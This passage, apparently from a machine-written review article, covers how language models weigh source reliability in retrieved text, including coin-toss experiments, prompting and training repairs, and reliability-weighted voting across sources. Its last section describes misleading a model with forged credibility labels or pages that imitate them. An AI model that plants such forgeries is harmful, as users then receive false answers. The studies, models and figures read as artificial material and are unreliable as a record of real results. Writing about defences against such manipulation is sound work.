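Even the measures taken without the passages show only what the model could recall, which it may not have used to answer. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the right value from memory for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage on 191 of them. So a model's ability to recall an answer is poor evidence that its answer came from memory.

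Abbas and colleagues tested only output probabilities, so hidden states or attention could still contain the missing information. One of their results suggests this is possible. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5 14B's answers included both the edited passage's value and the value learned in training, along with an objection that the source seemed wrong. To produce these answers, the model must have distinguished the passage's value from its own.

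### The content and weight of a belief

A model could give the same answer under two labels but hold it more firmly under one. Li and colleagues measured this firmness, or evidence weight, as the number of new observations a belief is worth. They called what the belief currently predicts its *content*. They used coin tosses, where probability theory gives an exact answer.

Suppose that every bias of the coin is equally likely at first. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

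$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

In their example, one estimate is based on one head in two tosses and the other on twenty heads in forty. Both have the same content, 50%, but the first has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 40, so one more head raises the first to 60% and the second only to 51%.

To measure weight in a language model, Li and colleagues gave it earlier evidence with a proportion $\pi$ of heads, then $m$ new tosses with a proportion $\kappa$ of heads. They fitted its new estimate to

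$$p_{\text{post}}=c+a\pi+S\kappa,$$

where $a$ is the remaining influence of the old evidence and $S$ is the influence of the new. The weight is

$$w=m\frac{a}{S}.$$

An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has $a=64/82$ and $S=16/82$, so $w=16\times 64/16=64$. If a model has $a=0.50$ and $S=0.38$ instead, its old evidence is worth only 21 tosses.

The earlier evidence was either a list of every toss or a summary of only the numbers of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin, so they should have the same weight. Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, asking for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the chance of heads on the next toss. The table shows how much weight five of the larger models gave to 64 tosses when they answered without reasoning.

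| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 when presented as a record and as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues confirmed the difference by matching records and summaries that led to nearly the same next-toss estimate and then adding the same 16 tosses. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary.

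The three smallest models gave a summary of 64 coin tosses only 0.7 to 3.5 times as much weight as a summary of 8, although they should have given it 8 times as much. This resembles a weak response to a confidence label, because the models used the proportion of heads but made little use of the number of tosses, which indicated how much to rely on that proportion.

When they reasoned before answering, three of the models usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then had the effect of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models also answered from counts they had got wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where Qwen3.8-27B's miscount should have changed the answer, its answer matched the miscount.

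### A source that is right 95% or 55% of the time

In another condition, the model at first received no tosses, only a source's report of the probability of heads. The prompt gave the source's past accuracy as either 95% or 55%. Li and colleagues' ideal observer assumes that an inaccurate report carries no information, so its starting estimate should be an average of the reported probability and 50%, weighted by the source's past accuracy. A report of 75% heads gives an estimate of 74% from the 95% source and 64% from the 55% source.

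New tosses should then quickly outweigh the report. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses land heads, the probability that the 95% source was right falls to about 1%. The table compares three models with this ideal when the question was about the next 100 tosses. An initial influence of 1 means the estimate fully followed the report. The last two columns give the share of that influence left after 16 tosses, averaged over runs with 25% heads and runs with 75% heads.

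| | Initial influence, 95% source | Initial influence, 55% source | Share left, 95% source | Share left, 55% source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal observer | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 | 0.74 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

The label had too little effect on the first estimate in all three models, and none in Gemma. In Qwen3-32B, it had a larger effect on how firmly the model held to the report. Recording only the first answer would have suggested that the label had no effect on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Its first answer barely differed between the sources, but it then kept 77% of the 95% source's influence and only 30% of the 55% source's.

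The models didn't follow one consistent rule for using the label. When the question was about the next toss, Qwen3-8B discounted the 55% source from the start and kept little of either report afterwards. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B most often weighed the chance that the source was right against the chance that it was wrong. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source once it had tosses to count. The prompt didn't specify what happens when the source is wrong, so the models had to make an assumption about that.

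Current proprietary models did better than the open models. After 16 new tosses, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave a source's report the weight of only about 1 to 2 tosses, close to what the ideal observer would give it, while the open models often gave it the weight of dozens. Gemini and Claude also gave records and summaries of 64 tosses weights between 58 and 66, although Claude's reasoning could not be switched off. GPT-6 Sol, answering without reasoning, gave summaries a weight of only 39 to 49.

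### Rereading the evidence

Li and colleagues propose that the open models don't store how much evidence supports an estimate, but recompute the estimate for each answer from the text they attend to. The weight given to the evidence would then depend on what they pick up from that text. For a retrieved passage, this would mean that the model has to use the reliability figure again when it answers, because it hasn't stored how strongly the passage supports 1959.

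They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by stopping the positions after a record from attending to the first 48 of its 64 tosses. The hidden states for the last 16 tosses stayed the same, because the model had still computed them with access to the earlier tosses. The record's influence on the estimate fell to 34% of its former level, and its weight fell to 29%. If the hidden states for the last 16 tosses had stored the full evidence, hiding the earlier tosses should have made little difference.

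They also tried to add a belief without evidence. They took the average difference between hidden states for coin-toss records with 75% and 25% heads, and added it once at the end of a balanced record. This changed the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B about as much as a real difference between records would. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. An unrelated passage of the same length didn't remove the change, so the new evidence caused the decline.

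Unlike the other models, Qwen3.8-27B kept the added belief at least as well as one from a real record. This may be because most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens, but it was the only model of this type in the experiment. Li and colleagues could test adding weight alone in only two models, and it failed in both. When they added the difference between records of 64 and 8 tosses to a short record, the short record's weight stayed at about 2 to 5 tosses.

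These interventions are causal evidence that the open models' answers depend on rereading the tosses. They don't show which attention heads do the rereading, and they can't rule out that the models store the weight in a form the researchers didn't test. Before running the larger models, Li and colleagues made seven predictions based on the smaller ones. The predictions about what determines the weight held in five of six cases, but those about its exact pattern held in only three of the eight cases the researchers could evaluate.

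### From coin tosses to retrieved prose

Li and colleagues didn't test retrieval, and their coin task leaves out much of what makes retrieved prose difficult. The models had no knowledge of the coin that could conflict with the report, and the report had no vivid details or repeated claims. Retrieved passages are usually testimony, so they are more like the reports from 95% and 55% sources than the records and summaries.

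One model's results show that the coin task can be a poor predictor of behavior on other tasks. Of the six models that Li and colleagues ran locally, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the 55% source from the start and gave up its report more readily. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the same model didn't respond to a source's stated accuracy on exam questions. It can use a stated accuracy in an explicit probability problem, but may not do so when a source gives an answer to an ordinary question.

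The distinction between content and weight probably carries over better than the numbers do, because any belief can have both. In the branch-line example, a model might answer 1959 under both labels and then read a second passage that gives 1964. If it gave up 1959 more easily when the first source was labeled as right only 55% of the time, the label would have had an effect that the first answer didn't show.

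## What attempted repairs reveal about the cause

Li and colleagues' coin experiments suggest that open models decide anew for each answer how much weight to give the evidence. If a model treats a source's reliability the same way, writing down a judgment of the source just before answering should lead it to give the label more weight. Researchers have tested this repair and several others, and because each changes a different part of the process, each also tests the explanations for the underuse.

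### Asking for a judgment of the source first

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested four alternatives to a plain question on Learn2Discern that allowed only a number as the reply. All four let the model write a short rationale first.

| Prompt | What it added | Effect compared with the plain question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step | A request to think step by step | Better results on two measures related to truth |
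| Rate the source | A reliability score from 0 to 1, and an instruction to update more for more reliable outlets | Higher source discernment |
| Bayesian | The same instruction, with the first answer as the prior and the claim as new evidence | Higher source discernment, but lower truth discernment |
| Defend the answer | A yes-or-no judgment of whether the first answer was correct, and an instruction to keep it if so | More correct answers kept |

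The Bayesian prompt lowered truth discernment because the models moved too far in general and gave up more of their correct answers.

Source discernment improved only slightly. The score was 0.089 with the rating prompt, compared with 0.02 and 0.03 on the plain question for two models that Ashkinaze and colleagues examined separately. The gain was small partly because the model's ratings were only moderately accurate. When the researchers compared the updates with the model's own ratings instead of the independent ones, the correlation rose to 0.46.

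Even 0.46 may overstate the ratings' influence on the answers. The prompt gave the claim before it asked for the rating, so a model that found a number implausible could have rated the outlet lower and also changed its answer less, even if the rating had no effect. Researchers could check this by replacing the written rating with a different one before the model answers.

The step-by-step prompt also let the models reason, but Ashkinaze and colleagues report gains from it only on measures related to truth. The two prompts that raised source discernment both told the models to update a lot for highly reliable sources and very little for unreliable ones. Reasoning was apparently not enough without that rule. This result fits the idea that models treat a passage as a request to use it, because the rule makes weighing the source part of the request. It also fits the pretraining argument, which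 implies that a written judgment of the source will help.

Schuster and colleagues tested nearly the reverse combination, giving models a rule but no chance to reason before answering. They told models to identify which sources supported each option, assess their credibility, and not let simple repetition influence the choice. But they read the answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so the models couldn't write the assessment down. The instruction weakened the effect of a repeated table more than the effect of two users who agreed, as it should. In most cases, it still didn't restore the models' original ranking of sources.

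### Training a model to disregard repetition

Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Let $U$ be a prompt with one copy of each of two conflicting tables, and $R$ the same prompt with one of the tables repeated. The original model $f_t$ stays fixed, and training adjusts a copy of it, $f_s$, to reduce

$$0.2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big)+0.8\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big).$$

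The first term keeps answers to unrepeated prompts close to the original model's answers. The second pulls the answer to a repeated prompt towards the one the original model gave without the repetition.

The training data covered only 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and individuals as the sources. The researchers tested the model on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as the sources, and averaged the results over seven training runs. They also prompted the trained model to consider credibility, so the "after" figures in the table reflect both the training and the prompt. All figures are in percentage points.

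| Comparison | Preference for government, before → after | Shift from repeating the other table, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government against no source | 29.6 → 21.5 | 45.9 → 9.6 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 → 9.1 | 33.2 → 7.2 |

In the first comparison, the repair removed 79.2% of the effect of repetition and kept 72.5% of the original preference. Repetition no longer reversed the average preference in either comparison, although the government's lead over a repeated social media table was only about 2 points.

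This result tests content salience. The trained model had mostly stopped responding to repetition, but it still preferred government over social media by only 9.1 points, far below the 36 justified for an agency that is right 90% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time. If repeated text were the main reason the model underused labels, it should have responded to them strongly. The training couldn't have closed the gap between 9.1 and 36 points, because its target was the original model's own weak preference.

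Deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in this experiment. Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates is harder in real retrieval, where copies are less obvious and it matters which sources repeat a claim.

### Teaching the difference between a copy and new evidence

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to make this distinction. Each prompt contains a yes-or-no question, such as one about a valve's position, and lists how many past measurements each source got right and wrong. Each report in the prompt either describes a new observation or identifies the earlier report it passes on.

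The target is the exact Bayesian answer. If a source has $c$ correct and $w$ incorrect past measurements, one new observation from it shifts the log-odds by

$$\log\frac{c+1}{w+1}.$$

The ones added to the counts come from assuming that every level of reliability was equally likely before the source had a record. A source with eight correct measurements and no errors therefore contributes $\log 9$, or 2.20, which raises an even prior to 90%. If three other people pass that observation on, the answer should stay at 90%, but a model that counted each repeat as a new observation from an equally good source would reach 99.98%. A second observation from a different source, one with five correct measurements and three errors, adds 0.41 and raises the answer from 90% to 93%.

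Ordinary training would show the model many such prompts with their correct probabilities. Huang and colleagues add rules that link different versions of the same problem. Let $z$ be the model's log-odds for "yes" and $t$ the correct log-odds. Two of the rules are

$$z_{\text{copies}}=z_{\text{base}},\qquad z_{\text{copies+new}}-z_{\text{copies}}=t_{\text{new}}-t_{\text{base}}.$$

Training penalizes the model for breaking any of three rules. Copies alone should change nothing, a new observation should have its full effect even after a series of copies, and the order of the reports should not matter.

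The researchers trained Qwen3 4B and Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, three times with the added rules and three times without. They tested the models mainly on problems that differed from the training set in subject, wording, numbers or the pattern of copying.

| Measure | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, with rules | Phi, ordinary | Phi, with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the shift from new evidence (log-odds) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
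| Drift after eight copies (log-odds) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Response to the difference between a copy and a new observation (1 is ideal) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The last row rules out the possibility that a model reduces its drift by ignoring every later report. It compares reports with the same author and stated result that differ only in whether the prompt describes them as copies or new observations.

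Scores were near zero after ordinary training, which used seven versions of each problem, none containing a report that was only a copy. Every additional report was new evidence, so the models gained nothing by reading where it came from. Once the training included copies, the same kind of wording had a large effect. The random tags in the implicit meta-learning experiment showed the same pattern.

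The comparison is less favorable to the method than it looks, because some of the improvement may come simply from training on copies rather than from the rules that link the versions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method used 13 versions of each problem, while ordinary training used seven.

The models learned to discount copies better than they learned to judge the strength of evidence from a source's track record. On problems with unfamiliar priors and track records, the gains were smaller and the models' probabilities were less accurate than after ordinary training. A model that has learned to discount copies may therefore still misjudge a stated reliability it hasn't seen before.

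Other researchers have given models credibility labels more directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Pan and colleagues (2024) that labels each retrieved document in the prompt as high or low in credibility, based on its source's reputation. Schuster and colleagues report that Pan's group also trained models to use such labels. Hwang and colleagues object that many sources have no clear reputation and that reputation can differ from accuracy. Deng and colleagues (2024) act directly on the copying step by adjusting the model's attention according to each document's credibility. But their method uses the model's own knowledge to judge the documents, and people often use retrieval because the model lacks that knowledge.

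### Moving the weighting outside the model

Hwang and colleagues' method, *reliability-aware RAG*, weights sources outside the language model. It divides the stored documents by source. For each question, the model reads documents from one source at a time and gives that source's answer, or "I don't know" if the documents don't contain one. One program then discards answers that the documents don't support, and another groups answers that mean the same thing. Ordinary code then adds up the weights of the sources behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

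The weights come from an earlier round of fact-checking questions, for which nobody has to supply the correct answers:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, treat the answer with the most weight behind it as correct for now.
3. Estimate each source's reliability $w_i$ as the share of its answers that match, leaving out "I don't know".
4. Set the source's weight to $v_i=Nw_i-1$, where $N$ is the number of sources, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

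Weighting sources by their reliability can change the answer. In one example, a yes-or-no question has an even prior. One source that is right 90% of the time says yes, and two independent sources that are right 60% of the time say no. A simple majority vote would give "no". With log-odds weights, the first source gets $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$, and the other two get $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ each, or 0.81 together. The difference of 1.39 favors "yes", making it 80% likely.

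Hwang and colleagues don't use log-odds as weights. With three sources, their formula gives 1.7 to the better source and 1.6 to the other two combined, so the better source still wins, but by much less. With nine sources, it gives 7.1 to the better source and 8.8 to the same two weaker ones, so the weaker pair wins even if the other six sources give no answer. That would be a mistake on a yes-or-no question, but it could be right on an open question, where two independent sources are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers, log-odds weights also favor the pair once there are more than five possible answers.

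In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, two sources dated the return of the television series *Shameless* to November 2018 and one gave the correct date, November 2017. A simple majority vote gave 2018. Their method selected 2017 because it had estimated the first two sources to be 26% and 32% reliable and the third to be 89% reliable.

On three question sets with artificial mixtures of true and false documents, the method beat ordinary RAG and majority voting, and it came close to a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities. In a test with nine sources, each right either 10% or 90% of the time, majority voting became much worse once more than four were unreliable, while the weighted vote held up well.

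The estimates were also fairly close for real sources. The method estimated reliabilities of 18% and 54% for two politicians, against 17% and 61% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It estimated 66% for a breaking-news account on X, against 74% by manual checking.

The estimation depends on true answers attracting more agreement than any particular false one. If several sites copy the same false story, step 2 may treat it as correct and raise their weights. The vote also has no minimum weight, so an unreliable source's answer is selected if it is the only one. The method as described wouldn't have prevented the failures in the SMeL Test where fan fiction was the only relevant document, but a developer could easily add a threshold because the weights are explicit.

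Reliability-aware RAG has a language model extract an answer from each source separately, then combines the answers in a vote weighted by source reliability. It works because models can extract the answers well enough for the vote to be useful, which suggests that combining answers is a larger problem than extracting them. The weighted vote beat ordinary RAG, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because separating the sources also removes competition between passages. The weighted vote also beat majority voting, which is a better comparison because it separates the sources too.

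### Supplying the missing knowledge

If models underuse sources mainly because they know too little about them, expert descriptions of those sources should help a lot. Ge, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* with CONFACT, a set of fact-checking questions for which Google returned pages on both sides. GPT-4 found 611 such questions, and human annotators confirmed the conflict in 287. The publisher descriptions came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for bias and factual accuracy.

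They used this information to remove pages from unreliable publishers, to rank passages by credibility as well as relevance, or to describe the publisher beside each passage in the prompt. The table shows the results for the 287 questions before and after adding the information. The correct answer was "no" for 82% of them, so the table uses macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" questions. A model that always answered "no" would score about 45.

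| Use of the publisher's background | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the prompt, direct answer | 63.8 → 66.5 | 67.8 → 68.1 | 67.9 → 69.8 |
| In the prompt, reasoning first | 65.5 → 66.1 | 64.3 → 67.8 | 68.0 → 72.4 |
| In the prompt, with an instruction to filter out unreliable information | 57.9 → 58.3 | 70.0 → 67.4 | 71.2 → 69.2 |
| Removing unreliable publishers | 63.8 → 63.0 | 67.8 → 67.8 | 67.9 → 68.2 |
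| Ranking by credibility and relevance | 63.8 → 60.5 | 67.8 → 61.7 | 67.9 → 64.1 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that source information helps significantly when the model has it while answering. They report a 10-point F1 gain for Llama 3.1 on the larger set, but adding expert descriptions to an otherwise identical prompt on that set raises F1 by less than 2 points. The smaller set has only 287 questions, so many of the differences in the table could also be due to chance.

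Ranking by credibility made every model worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible publishers don't always have the most relevant evidence, and that reducing a description to a score loses information. Removing a misleading page can also take away a contrast that would help the model recognize the false claim.

The small gains are evidence against ignorance of sources as the main cause, but they don't rule it out, because the website hadn't rated every publisher and a generally reliable publisher can be wrong about a particular claim. Ge and colleagues didn't calculate how well an ideal reader would do with the same descriptions, so it is unclear how much improvement was possible.

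### Whether a successful repair identifies the cause

A repair can work without acting on the cause of the problem. The weighted vote would help equally whether labels had little effect because of pretraining, rewards or the way attention copies answers, since ordinary code does the weighting. Improvement after training is similarly weak evidence about the cause, because training can teach a model a new skill or make up for a fault elsewhere in the computation.

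Failed repairs can be more informative than successful ones. If removing a proposed obstacle changes little, something else must also be limiting the effect of labels. The largest improvements therefore matter less here than the weak effect of the expert descriptions and the weak preference for government sources after training against repetition.

Deliberately producing the failure would be even stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues came close with their ordinary training, in which every report was described as new. The models learned almost no response to the difference between copies and new observations, so uninformative training examples can be enough to leave a label with almost no influence. This doesn't show that the developers' original training had the same effect, and the results don't include the models' responses before either kind of training in the study.

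A follow-up could measure those responses first, then vary the share of copies in the training data. It could also test whether the trained models became better at using a stated accuracy of 5% or 95% on exam questions. If they did, the two failures would probably share a cause; otherwise, models may have to learn each kind of label separately.

### Costs and false labels

Prompting is the simplest repair because it needs only some extra text for each answer, but it can make models too easily persuaded, as the Bayesian prompt did. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, as well as examples in which the right answer depends on the label. The weighted vote requires many calls to the model. With 1,000 sources, querying all of them took 1,000 calls per question and gave 78.0% accuracy, but starting with the most reliable sources and stopping once four had an answer took about nine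 calls and gave 76.8%.

A more serious problem is that a model that follows labels more closely is easier to mislead with false ones. Suppose a page is labeled as right 95% of the time but is right only 5% of the time. A model that trusted the label and followed the Bayesian benchmark would raise its probability for the page's answer from 10% to 86%, when it should lower it to 2%. The same label would make little difference to Gemma 4 E2B. Underusing labels therefore gives some protection against forged ones, which a repair could remove.

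Even a modest rate of forgery should reduce trust considerably. If a fifth of the pages labeled 95% are right only 5% of the time, pages with that label are right 77% of the time overall. On a four-option question, this lowers the justified shift from 4.04 to 2.31.

In Learn2Discern, Ashkinaze and colleagues chose the outlets independently of the claims' accuracy, so a reliable outlet was as likely as an unreliable one to appear with a false figure. A model that moved its answers further toward reliable outlets' figures would score higher on source discernment in this test, but there is no reason to expect its answers to be closer to the truth.

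Huang and colleagues assume that the prompt correctly identifies which reports are copies. A model trained with their method would tend to count a copied claim again if someone described it as a new observation, and to ignore a real observation if someone described it as a copy.

Labels can also be wrong even when no one has forged them. CONFACT's annotators rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. Ge and colleagues also had a language model describe publishers that the website hadn't rated. This covered more sources but didn't clearly improve results overall. Llama 3.1 with reasoning scored 61.2 on the 287 questions, down from 66.1 with expert descriptions alone.

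Estimating reliability from a source's record is safer than accepting a page's description of itself. But a publisher can still build up a good record and then spread a false story, and Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacked account could spread one before the next update of the reliability weights. If the developer's software passes the estimate to a language model as a label, it has to stop retrieved pages from imitating that label, because the model receives the label and the pages as tokens in the same prompt.
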